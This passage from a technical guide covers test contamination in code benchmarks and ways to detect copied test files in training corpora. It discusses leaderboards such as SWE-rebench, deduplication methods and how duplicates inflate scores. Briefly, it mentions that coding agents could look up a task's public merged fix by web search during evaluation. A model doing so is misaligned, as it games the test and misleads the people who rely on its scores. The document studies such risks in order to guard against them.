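The SWE-rebench team compares each task's creation date with each model's release date, which is stricter than using the stated cutoff. On its leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026), a result turns red if the chosen period includes tasks that predate the model's release. The February 2026 period has 57 tasks from 46 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%. With so few tasks, small differences in rank mean little. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the next update combined March, April and part of May into a batch of 110 tasks. According to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*, the team has since added Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript.

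Fresh tasks can still leak during the test, because the merged fix is on the public web by then. The SWE-rebench team turned off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that it hadn't relied on web searches beyond the task's own repository.

SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, works in a similar way but limits itself to popular projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* started with 8,577 Python repositories with over 1,000 stars and kept 2,609 after checks on activity and licences. The set grew from 1,319 tasks in 93 repositories to 1,890 in 223 by the conference version of the paper. The project's main page, *SWE-bench-Live*, gives a schedule of 50 new verified Python issues a month. Its dataset page listed 413 tasks in a multi-language version in March 2026.

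Only part of SWE-bench-Live is updated with new tasks. The team froze two smaller subsets to keep scores comparable and evaluation costs low, but as with any fixed test set, newer models may have seen those tasks in training. In December 2025, Microsoft warned that Claude 4.5 might have seen the answers to some tasks because its knowledge ran to July 2025. Users who know a model's training cutoff can avoid this problem by using the evaluation program to select tasks from later months.

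LiveCodeBench uses problems from contest sites such as LeetCode. Their publication dates are unusually good evidence of when the problems became available, because organisers have to keep a contest problem secret until the contest starts, although they may adapt an older one. The sixth release covers May 2023 to April 2025, so it is too old to be an uncontaminated test of most models released in 2026. In AI Engineer's account of a talk by Naman Jain, one of the benchmark's creators, a DeepSeek model solved roughly 50% of the problems published before September 2023, which Jain gave as its release date, but only 15–20% of those published afterwards. This is the clearest drop at a cutoff among these benchmarks, though the account doesn't identify the exact model.

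Uncheatable Eval uses text published in the previous week or two, including code from new GitHub projects. A new project can contain old files, so some of this code may already be in the training data of public models. Jellyfish042 (2024), in *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval*, states that text this recent cannot be in that data, but this is certain only for text written in those two weeks.

### Why a drop after the cutoff may not mean contamination

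A model may do worse on code from after its cutoff because it memorised some of the earlier code, because the newer code is harder, or both. Programmers adopt new libraries and language features, and the mix of projects changes. Even a model that had never seen the test files could do worse on code that uses a library released last month. Newer code can also be easier, for example if more of it comes from standard templates.

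Scores can change noticeably even when the model doesn't. In the June 2026 edition of Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, Google's Gemma 4 31B compressed Python files to 4.73% of their original size. In the July edition, the figure was 4.15%, a 12% improvement. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the files. We can't tell how much of it is a real change in Python code and how much is chance variation from drawing 500 samples.

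For repository tasks, the size of the fixes greatly affects scores. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of tasks whose original fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or changed over 100 lines. If a tenth of the tasks shifted from the easy group to the hard one, the overall score would fall by about 4 percentage points, even without contamination.

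The same system solved 43.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, but only 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. The team suggested that models may be overfitted to the older benchmark. That may be part of the explanation, but human reviewers had also removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which an automated pipeline can't do as well. The success rate on new tasks was 23% for projects already in SWE-bench and 19% for other projects. So knowing the projects may help, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

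A comparison within SWE-bench-Live is more informative, because the same pipeline produced all the tasks. The success rate stayed roughly stable from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, apart from a small dip in the last quarter of 2024. Anthropic puts the end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data in late 2024, so most of these tasks came before the cutoff, and those from the first quarter of 2025 came after it. If the model had memorised many of the earlier fixes, we would expect its success rate to drop in early 2025, but it didn't. Changes in task difficulty could still hide a small effect.

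Broken tasks can also distort the comparison. Old projects often fail to install because their dependencies have changed, so SWE-bench-Live restricts the installer to package versions that existed at the time of the original code. Microsoft notes that tasks can still stop working, and recommends running the gold patch three times first and dropping the tasks it fails. If older tasks are broken more often than newer ones, a model's score on them will be too low, which could hide contamination.

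Old and new exercises are also hard to compare because they may differ in more than age. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) gave four models 20 widely circulated LeetCode problems and 20 that had appeared in March 2025. They introduced typos and synonyms into the problem descriptions and measured how much the generated code changed. It changed more for the new problems, which the researchers attributed to contamination of the old ones. But it changed most for open-ended tasks they had written themselves, even though the new LeetCode problems should have been just as unseen. This suggests that a model's answers are also more stable when the type of exercise is familiar. The test measured only how similar the programs were, not whether they were correct.

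### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A good remedy is to test two models with different cutoffs on code from the same two periods. If the newer code is harder, both models should score lower on it. If the newer model has memorised files from the earlier period, its score should drop more than that of the older model, which couldn't have seen code from either period. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

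Suppose the older model's training data ends in June 2024 and the newer model's in June 2025. We score both on files from early 2025 and early 2026, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| | Early 2025 files | Early 2026 files | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| Newer model | 0.42 | 0.48 | +0.06 |

Looking at the newer model alone, we might blame contamination for the whole increase of 0.06. But the older model got worse by 0.04 on the same files, and it had seen neither group. That part is probably drift. The remaining 0.02 is our estimate of how much the newer model gained from having training data that covered early 2025. If $L_{m,t}$ is the loss of model $m$ on period $t$, the calculation is

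$$D = (L_{\text{new},2} - L_{\text{new},1}) - (L_{\text{old},2} - L_{\text{old},1}).$$

The result depends on the assumption that drift would otherwise have affected both models equally. This assumption fails if the newer model learned about the libraries of early 2025 from other projects, without ever seeing the test files. It would then do especially well on code from that period, and $D$ would be positive even without contamination. So $D$ measures the advantage of having trained on that period, which can come from more than memorising particular files.

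The estimate of drift also depends on whether we compare absolute or percentage increases. An increase of 0.04 on a loss of 0.50 is 8%, and if we expected the newer model's loss to grow by the same percentage, drift would account for about 0.034 of its increase rather than 0.04. It is better to compare several models of similar strength over many time periods and look for a change at each model's own cutoff. LLM-Compressive's *Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression* collected suitable data, with new samples of code and other material for every month from 2017 to 2024. It treats worsening compression over time as overfitting, but drift could produce the same curve. A bend in one model's curve at its cutoff, while the other models' curves continue as before, would be more convincing evidence of overfitting.

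Badertdinov and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3, released before either period, scored 19.1% on the January tasks and 21.9% on the later ones. The version released in late March 2025, which could in principle have trained on the January tasks, scored 21.7% and 21.3%. The later version therefore lost 3.2 points relative to the earlier one, the direction we would expect from contamination.

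The evidence is weak, though, and chance could well explain the result. Variation between repeated runs alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Results on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues also suggest that the later version's knowledge ends around July 2024, well before January 2025.

GPT-4.1 was the only model that Badertdinov and colleagues singled out for a noticeable decline, from 31.1% to 26.7%. Contamination could explain the decline only if later training included the January tasks, because OpenAI gives June 2024 as GPT-4.1's cutoff, which is before both periods. The method would still seem to point to contamination, since the four models released before 2025 improved by about 2 points on average. The published percentages imply 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second. With samples of that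 size, the choice of tasks alone could give the difference between two scores near 30% a standard error of up to about 6 points. A fall of 4.4 points is well within that range, and a monthly batch of 50 tasks would be noisier still.

Jain's figures for DeepSeek are harder to dismiss because the fall from 50% to below 20% is much larger than any of these differences and coincides with the model's release. We could rule out a change in the problems as the cause if we knew that the scores of models with later cutoffs did not fall at the same point.

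### New code that AI wrote

Another problem is that AI wrote much of the code published after a recent cutoff. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions committed by programmers in the United States and about 12% of those in China. The estimates come from applying a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions to millions of GitHub commits, so they depend on the classifier's accuracy and cover only one language. They also predate most current coding agents, so the share in a sample from 2026 is almost certainly higher.

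Such a file can be entirely new and still be easy to predict. Suppose the text comes from a source that chooses tokens with probabilities $q$, and we score it with a model that assigns probabilities $p$. The expected loss is

$$E[\text{loss}] = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \parallel p).$$

The entropy, $H(q)$, measures how unpredictable the source is. $D_{KL}(q \parallel p)$ is the extra loss from the difference between the model's distribution $p$ and the source's distribution $q$, and it is never negative. This extra loss can be large for human code, but it is zero if the model being tested generated the file with the same settings and context.

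Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If programmers use the three equally often, the model's average loss is about 2.05 bits. If the model wrote the text by sampling from its own probabilities, the average is about 1.16 bits. Coding tools often favour the most likely tokens, and if the model always picked the top one, the loss would be 0.51 bits. A file written this way would look as if the model had memorised it, although it was never in the training data.

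A model's advantage on files it wrote is weaker in practice, because it wrote them with the user's instructions in its context, which are usually missing from the file, and the programmer may have edited the result. But the advantage can extend to related models, because models from the same developer often share training data and some developers train their models on the output of others. A raw-file test set from 2026 may therefore favour the model families that programmers use most, since more of the files resemble what those models would write.

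AI-written code can also distort the comparison between periods. If the later files contain more code from the newer model's family, that model's loss on them will be lower, which may hide signs that it memorised the earlier files. The opposite can happen if the older model's family wrote more of the later code. Date-based membership tests, which compare files from before and after a cutoff, have the same weakness.

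Repository tasks are less exposed, because the tests check what the code does, not whether it resembles the original. But a hidden test may call a new function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and a model related to the one that wrote the fix might be more likely to guess that name. Since the February 2026 update, SWE-rebench has provided the names and signatures of such functions for some tasks. The team did this so that valid solutions wouldn't fail over a mismatched name, but it should also reduce any such advantage.

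Filtering can remove some AI-written code. The easiest signs to find are commits that list an AI tool as co-author, accounts that belong to coding agents, and instruction files for those agents in the repository. An instruction file doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular function, and filtering misses AI-written code that has none of these signs, such as most code pasted from a chat window.

A classifier can find more AI-written files, but it will miss some and wrongly flag some human ones. Suppose that AI wrote 400 of 1,000 files, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. It removes 360 AI-written files and 30 human ones, which lowers the AI-written share from 40% to about 7% (40 of the remaining 610 files). However, the 30 human files are unlikely to be a random selection, since classifiers tend to flag plain, conventional code. Removing them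 would make the remaining sample somewhat harder than human code in general.

Discarding files because the tested model predicts them well would remove the files on which it does best, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and make its score meaningless. Using only code from before 2021 would avoid nearly all AI-written code, but current models have probably trained on most of that older code. It seems best to keep the recent files, mark those with signs of AI authorship, and report scores with and without the marked files. If removing the marked files changes the ranking of the models, the builder shouldn't rely on that ranking.

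## Finding copies of test files in known training corpora

As the re-uploaded parser.py showed, a file's dates don't always reveal that it is a copy of older code, so the builder also has to search for its contents. The builder can search an open pretraining corpus directly. If the corpus is closed, the builder can search The Stack as a substitute. The builder can't change what the model was trained on, so they have to remove any test file that has a copy in the corpus.

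Exact copies are easy to find, but programmers often change what they copy. They may add a licence header, rename a variable, or paste one function into a much larger file. The main search methods differ in which of these altered copies they can find.

| Method | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the raw file | Identical copies | Copies with any change, even one space | One lookup per test file |
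| Hash without comments and whitespace | Copies with new comments or formatting | Any change to the code itself | A parser for each language and a pass over the corpus |
| Token sets | Copies with small edits or reordered functions | Fragments, heavy renaming | A comparison for every pair of files |
| MinHash with banding | Most similar files | Fragments, copies with many scattered edits | One pass over the corpus |
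| N-gram overlap | Passages copied into other files | Renamed or rewritten code | One pass, or a large index |
| Comparison by meaning | Much rewritten code | Whatever the models misjudge | Many days of GPU time |

### Hashing whole files

The check that takes the least computation is to hash each test file and look up the result in the corpus. Version 2 of The Stack uses Git's hash. Version 3 hashes only the text, in UTF-8, so the builder may have to convert a file to that encoding first. The full release of version 3 is better for this check than the training subset, because Hugging Face removed near-duplicates and personal data from the subset.

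A copy with a new licence header has a different hash. The builder can still match it by removing comments and whitespace before hashing, but then has to process the corpus the same way, since the published hashes are for unmodified files. Removing comments also requires a parser for each language. In Python, for example, a # sign can start a comment or be part of a string.

Exact matching misses many copies, even after comments are removed. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) examined ten datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. Duplicates still made up 20.7% of the files in one JavaScript dataset and 6.6% in a Python one. Most of the JavaScript near-duplicates were different versions of the same file or configuration-like files with different values, which still differ without their comments.

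### Comparing files as sets of tokens

To find these near-duplicates, Allamanis adapted SourcererCC, a tool for detecting copied code. The program extracts a file's identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and its literals (numbers and strings). It then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two files $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The program measures the similarity between two files' tokens twice, first counting each distinct token once and then counting repeated tokens as often as they occur. It treats the files as duplicates if the first similarity is above 0.8 and the second above 0.7. It skips files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens. Allamanis checked 200 of the resulting pairs by hand, and all were duplicates.

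Suppose parser.py has 500 tokens, including 300 identifiers and literals, 60 of them distinct. Somebody copies the file and renames a variable that occurs 20 times. The two versions share 59 of 61 distinct tokens, a similarity of 0.97. Counting repeats, they share 280 of 320, or 0.88, so the program finds the copy. It would also find a copy with the functions in a different order, because it ignores the order of tokens. But if the copier renames 30 of the 60 distinct tokens, the similarity for distinct tokens falls to 30/90, or 0.33, and the program misses the copy.

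The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Allamanis's program took 5 hours on a 16-core machine to find the duplicates among 112,000 files, which form about 6.3 billion pairs. At that rate, the same machine would take about a year to compare 2,000 test files with the 5.28 billion distinct files collected for version 1 of The Stack, which would involve 10.6 trillion pairs.

### MinHash and banding

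MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, makes the comparison much faster. It replaces each file with a short list of numbers, called a signature, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two files from their signatures.

The program first cuts each file into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of tokens. Take two one-line files, `total = price + tax` and `total = price + fee`. With three-token shingles, each file has three, and the files share two of the four distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.5. The program then applies several hash functions, each of which turns every shingle into an effectively random number:

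| Shingle | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total = price` | Both files | 52 | 11 | 70 | 38 |
| `= price +` | Both files | 17 | 64 | 45 | 90 |
| `price + tax` | First file | 88 | 39 | 23 | 61 |
| `price + fee` | Second file | 31 | 75 | 58 | 20 |

For each hash function, the program keeps only the smallest hash value for each file. The first file's signature is (17, 11, 23, 38) and the second's is (17, 11, 45, 20). The signatures agree in two of the four places, so the estimated similarity of the files is 0.5.

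Each distinct shingle in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest number in a given column. The signatures agree in that place only when the shingle with the smallest number is in both files, because otherwise the file that contains it has a lower minimum than the other. The chance of agreement is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles, which is $J$.

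With $n$ hash functions, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{J(1-J)/n}$. The standard error is 0.25 for the four functions in the example, so the estimate was exact only by luck. With 256 functions and a similarity of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.03.

Signatures are quick to compare, but there would still be trillions of pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them by dividing each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers. The program compares two files only if all the numbers in at least one band agree, and it finds such files quickly by sorting them into buckets by the contents of each band. If two files have similarity $s$, a given band agrees with probability $s^r$. All $b$ bands fail to agree with probability $(1-s^r)^b$, so the chance that the program compares the files is

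$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

| Similarity | 32 bands of 8 | 10 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 59% |
| 0.9 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The 32 bands of 8 are an illustration, but the other column shows settings used in practice. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (Mify Team, Infosys AI Research, 2025) reports using 10 bands of 11 with a threshold of 0.75 to remove duplicates from mathematical training data. With these settings, two documents with a similarity of exactly 0.75 had only a 35% chance of being compared. This may be good enough for thinning out training data, but a test builder would miss too many copies. Using more and shorter bands finds more copies, but it also means comparing more pairs that turn out not to match.

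A test builder can put the test files' bands in a table, then read through the corpus once and check each corpus file against the table. This avoids storing signatures for the whole corpus.

Long shingles make MinHash sensitive to scattered edits. The 500-token parser.py has 496 five-token shingles. Renaming the variable that occurs 20 times can change 100 of them, so the two versions share 396 of 596 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.66. That is below a threshold of 0.7, although the token-set comparison found this copy easily.

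### The Stack v3 as an index of public code

To find near-duplicates in version 3 of The Stack, Hugging Face used 256 hash functions ("permutations"), five-token shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.7. For version 1, Kocetkov and colleagues also used 256 hash functions, but with a threshold of 0.85. Even at that stricter threshold, 38.6% of the permissively licensed files were near-duplicates of others.

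Hugging Face compared files in all languages together, so it could match two copies of a header file even if one was labelled C and the other C++. This doesn't mean it could recognise a Python program translated into Java. Hugging Face also checked how similar the files in each candidate pair were, because two quite different files can agree in one band by chance.

It then joined matching pairs into clusters. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C don't match each other. Jaccard distance, $1-J$, obeys the triangle inequality, so A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.4, but files connected through a longer chain may have nothing in common.

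The training subset contains only one file from each cluster, but the full release contains every file and gives its cluster number. The builder can therefore use the full release as an index of code that was already public in August 2025. If a test file's hash is in the release, the builder can see which repositories contain the file and list its near-duplicates.

A file that isn't in the release has no cluster number, so the builder has to compute its signature and compare it with the signatures of the corpus files. The builder probably has to recompute those too, because the release doesn't appear to include them. The corpus files are divided by language. A builder testing on Python can download only the Python files, but will then miss copies labelled as another language. Comparing with only one file per cluster saves time but can also miss copies, since files in a cluster may differ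 considerably.

A match doesn't prove that the model saw the code, since the matching copy may have appeared only after the model's training cutoff. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence that the model didn't see it, because the crawl left out Git history, other branches and most forks. Some builders choose copyleft code because many model developers avoid it. The release excludes files under non-permissive licences, so these builders have to search other corpora as well, as The Heap did.

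### Finding copied fragments

If somebody pastes a 100-line test file unchanged into a 2,000-line file, the two files have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.05. A better measure is the share of the test file's n-grams (runs of $n$ words, tokens or characters) that occur in the corpus, which is 100% in this example.

Model developers mostly use n-gram matching to remove known benchmarks from their training data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and low cost. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes indexing the 8-grams in its benchmarks and searching for them in every training document. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data were contaminated.

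Such checks don't always cover the whole corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) concentrated its checks on later stages of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end. Developers also can't remove a test set they don't know about, so a new set needs its own check.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched corpora for 50-character strings from 24 benchmarks. They called an item dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred in a corpus. In each of the four corpora for which they published rates, at most 1.4% of the items in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, were dirty. For SWE-bench, the maximum was 0.2%, or one task out of 500. But they searched mostly web text, and only for the questions, so source files with the solutions could still be in a code corpus.

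Short n-grams produce many false matches. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) found that 79% of the 10-character strings in a large part of the Pile recurred elsewhere in that part, compared with 7.5% of the 25-character strings and 1.6% of the 50-character strings. The rates are probably higher for code, which is more repetitive than ordinary text.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which presents a system for writing formal proofs, used a shorter matching window for Lean code (5) than for English (10). The stated reason is that formal code has a less varied vocabulary. That seems to me a better argument for a longer window, because less varied text produces more matches by chance. These false matches were tolerable in this case because each one removed only a training example.

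Many matches are harmless. *MidTool* (2026) reports fewer than 20 candidate matches in the training data, all of them generic text about programming interfaces. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), 22.8% of the items in one test set overlapped with the training data, largely because of boilerplate and short titles such as "Copy an array".

One remedy is to ignore common n-grams. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) counted a match as contamination only if the n-gram occurred fewer than 10 times in the corpus. This works well for stock phrases, but in code it could miss copies of popular libraries, which are the files a model is most likely to have memorised.

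### Renamed and rewritten code

Thorough renaming defeats all these methods because they compare names. In *SWHForest*, Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) compared the structure of code instead. They parsed each function, method and class into a syntax tree, removed the names and literal values, and hashed the rest. Renaming doesn't change this hash, but adding a statement does. Their index covers 52.1 million files in only 37.7 GB because it contains no source text.

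In a sample of 100,000 Python and JavaScript files, 73% of the definitions whose structure was repeated more than 100 times differed in their names or values from the others with the same structure. Of those that differed, 88% had a five-token similarity below 0.7 to every other member of their group, so MinHash would probably have missed them.

Pennino and colleagues also inspected 60 such pairs by hand, and all were boilerplate, such as functions that only return a stored value. A model gains little from having seen code like this. The index is more useful for short exercises. It returned matches for the reference solutions of 227 out of 496 MBPP problems, and in 39 of the 50 they checked, the matching code did the same task.

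Finding code that someone has rewritten from scratch requires comparing meaning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test problem, they took the closest matches and asked a language model whether solving the training example would be enough to solve the test problem.

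They found such duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. A standard 13-gram check would have removed only 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. Seven standard methods combined would have removed only 10.9% and 0.6%.

The comparison is compute-intensive and imperfect. Embedding 260 GB of text took eight high-end GPUs about two days, so the 113.7 TB of The Stack v3 would take roughly 7,000 GPU-days at that rate. The judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs the researchers considered different. It also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other.

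It is also debatable whether all these duplicates count as contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written independently. If a builder removed every file with an equivalent somewhere on GitHub, hardly any ordinary code would be left. For raw files, I think it's reasonable to ignore independent solutions, because they don't help a model much in predicting the exact text. They matter more for repository tasks, where any working solution passes the tests.

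For tasks, the builder can use methods that need little compute to make a shortlist, then have a language model judge it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using this approach on post-training data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. The filtering removed only about 0.09% of the samples, but these matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

### Tools for searching open corpora

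Several public tools let builders search a corpus without downloading it. The simplest is BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?*, which lists the repositories that a given GitHub user has in a chosen version of The Stack. BigCode trained StarCoder on version 1.2 and StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1, so those are the versions to check. The tool searches by username, not file contents, so even if it finds nothing, the user's code may still be in the dataset as a copy in someone else's repository.

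BigCode also offers StarCoder Search and StarCoder2 Search, which look for code snippets. According to *StarCoder* (2023), that model's search index ranks files by similarity to the query, so it can find inexact copies.

Data Portraits check only whether a string occurs in a corpus, but they need very little space. They use a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the program applies several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a string, it applies the same hash functions and looks at the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the string was never added, so the filter gives no false negatives. If all of them are 1, the string was probably added, but other strings may have set the same bits, so false positives are possible.

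An ideal Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of $p$ needs $-\ln p/(\ln 2)^2$ bits per string, however long the strings are. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 14.4 bits, and Marone and Van Durme used about 14. Their filter for the roughly 800 GB of code that BigCode used to train StarCoder takes up 26 GB.

To save space, Data Portraits stores only consecutive, non-overlapping 50-character strings from the training corpus in a Bloom filter. A query checks every 50-character string in the test file, including overlapping ones. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain a complete stored string, but the tool can miss shorter passages and copies with an edit in every stored string. It can therefore give false negatives even though the Bloom filter itself can't.

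A 2,000-character file contains 1,951 overlapping 50-character strings, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% we would expect about two false hits, and a single hit is weak evidence of copying. A real copy produces a chain of hits exactly 50 characters apart, and the chance that two given strings are both false hits is about one in a million.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used a 90 GB portrait of The Stack v2 to check 16,899 pairs of one-line Java bugs and their fixes. Most of the lines were too short to check alone, so they added surrounding code to reach 99 characters. They found neither version in the corpus for 67% of the pairs. But some of the matches may be wrong, because a 50-character hit may cover only about half of a padded line and miss the characters that differ between the bug and the fix.

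A builder who wants to see the matching documents needs a full index. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts all occurrences of a string next to each other, so the program can find and count them quickly. The index takes 7 bytes per token. The downloadable version of Dolma 1.7 is 20 TiB, according to infini-gram's *Python Package*.

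Most builders will find it easier to use infini-gram's online service. Its *API Endpoint* lists indexes of the Pile, RedPajama and the training data of several OLMo 2 models, among others, but no index of The Stack alone. The service only finds matches that start and end at token boundaries, so a query that begins in the middle of a word can fail.

Infini-gram mini, from Xu, Liu and colleagues, doesn't have this restriction because it searches raw bytes. It compresses the text and the index together, which reduces the index to 44% of the corpus's size, but queries take seconds instead of a fraction of a second. It covers about 46 TB, mostly web pages, so it's better suited to finding the issue texts of repository tasks than source files. It finds only exact, case-sensitive matches.

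### Choosing a threshold

All these methods except exact hashing need a threshold. A strict threshold excludes test files that only loosely resemble something in the corpus, which removes a lot of ordinary code. Pennino and colleagues found that 33.8% of non-trivial Java definitions had a structure that occurred more than 100 times, compared with 4.4% in C. A strict threshold would probably remove far more Java than C, and the remaining Java files would be unusual.

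A strict threshold can noticeably change the score by removing conventional files. Suppose a model averages 0.50 bits per byte on 1,000 files, and the threshold removes 300 conventional files on which the model averages 0.36. It averages 0.56 on the other 700, so it now looks 12% worse, even if it had memorised none of the 300 files.

If the similarity threshold is too high, copies stay in the test set. The copy of parser.py with one renamed variable had a five-token similarity of 0.66, so either threshold used for The Stack would miss it. Those thresholds were chosen for removing duplicates from training data, where missing some copies does little harm, but each copy missed in a test set may inflate the score.

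The best way to choose a similarity threshold is to sample pairs from each range of scores, such as 50 between 0.5 and 0.6 and another 50 between 0.6 and 0.7, and judge by hand how many are real copies. If 45 of the 50 pairs in one range are copies but only 5 in the next range down are, the threshold belongs at the boundary between the two ranges. It may differ between languages, and the builder should set it before scoring any models so that the results can't influence the choice.

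Removing known libraries first makes matching easier, because the builder can then ignore very common shingles without letting popular files through. When only part of a raw file matches, the builder can also keep the whole file as context for the model but exclude the copied passage from the loss calculation.

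## How much duplicated code changes measured scores

How much copied code distorts a score depends on how many test files have copies in the training data and how much better the model does on those files. Knowing the size of the distortion helps because searching for copies takes a lot of computing, and a strict search also removes ordinary code.

### How much of GitHub is copied

The most detailed count comes from *DéjàVu*, a 2017 study by Lopes, Maj and colleagues that Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, reprints in full. Lopes and colleagues downloaded about 4.5 million GitHub projects in four languages, leaving out forks. The projects contained 428 million source files, of which only 85 million were distinct, so about 80% of the files were repeats. (The study's abstract says 70%, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

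| | Java | C and C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files (millions) | 72.9 | 61.6 | 31.6 | 261.7 |
| Distinct files | 60% | 27% | 29% | 6% |
| Distinct, ignoring comments, spacing and token order | 56% | 23% | 27% | 5% |
| Distinct, with no near-duplicate | 30% | 13% | 19% | 3% |
| Projects with at least 80% of their files found elsewhere | 9% | 16% | 11% | 31% |

JavaScript's figure is so extreme because some projects include their "node_modules" folder, where the package manager npm puts the libraries it downloads for a project. Developers are supposed to leave this folder out of their repositories. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects included it, but those folders held almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Máj gives a duplication rate of 89% even without them.

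Libraries were also the main cause in the other languages. Lopes and colleagues traced 80 of the most copied files in each language and found that most came from a few well-known projects, such as Boost in C++, and none from tutorials or Stack Overflow. Near-duplicates more often came from code generators. Of 20 random near-duplicate Python pairs, 17 were start-up files that the web framework Django generates for every new project. Empty and tiny files were common too, but excluding files with fewer than 50 tokens hardly changed the duplication rates.

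Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars, the duplication rates were much lower, at 9% for Java, 28% for Python and 44% for JavaScript. This is partly because a smaller collection contains fewer of each file's copies. The same effect can mislead the builder of a held-out set, because a sample of 2,000 files may contain no repeats even if most of the files have copies in the training corpus.

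The figures for The Stack suggest that copying is still just as common. Only about 10% of the files that Kocetkov and colleagues cloned in 2021 and 2022 were distinct, although their count covers many more languages and file types. But there is still plenty of original code to sample. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) studied 4 billion distinct source files in the Software Heritage archive and found that the number of never-before-seen files had grown exponentially for over 40 years.

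### What copies do to an average

Allamanis, whose duplicate finder we met in the last section, also worked out how repeats change an average score. Suppose a test set has $|D|$ files, of which $|X|$ are distinct. The share of repeats is $d = (|D| - |X|)/|D|$, and the measured score is

$$\hat{f} = (1-d)\,\bar{f} + d\,\beta,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average score when each distinct file counts once, and $\beta$ is the average score on the repeats. For example, if 200 of 1,000 test files are repeats, $d$ is 0.2. If the model scores 50% on the distinct files and 80% on the repeats, the measured score is $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 80 = 56\%$.

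Repeats within the test set only change how much each file counts. A file with ten copies counts ten times, which raises the average if the model does well on that file and lowers it otherwise. In Allamanis's experiments, this made little difference on average. Repeats within the training set make the model use more of its capacity on the repeated files. Cross-set duplicates, which are test files with a copy in the training set, are the most harmful because the model can do well on them by memorizing the copies. The same arithmetic applies to cross-set duplicates if $d$ is the share of test files with a copy in training and $\beta$ is the score on those files.

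### Experiments with and without copies

To measure the effect, Allamanis randomly split 112,000 JavaScript files from a public dataset into training (50%), validation (10%) and test (40%) sets. He trained a simple neural network to predict the next token from the few before it. He scored the same network on the test set with and without the cross-set duplicates, so any difference between the two scores must come from the test files. He repeated this on five random splits.

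The duplicates raised the network's accuracy from 49.1% to 55.1% and lowered its perplexity from 9.4 to 7.5. The loss fell by 10%, from about 3.23 to 2.91 bits per token. That is a large change for a raw-file test set, where builders often compare models that differ by only a few percent.

The effect was greatest for identifiers, on which accuracy doubled from 8.6% to 17.7%. Most identifiers are rare, so a model has little chance of guessing one in a new file, but it can recall one from a file it has seen. Keywords and punctuation are predictable in any file, so a copy helps less with them. Allamanis found the same pattern in several stronger systems of the time:

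| What the system predicts | System | Without cross-set duplicates | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
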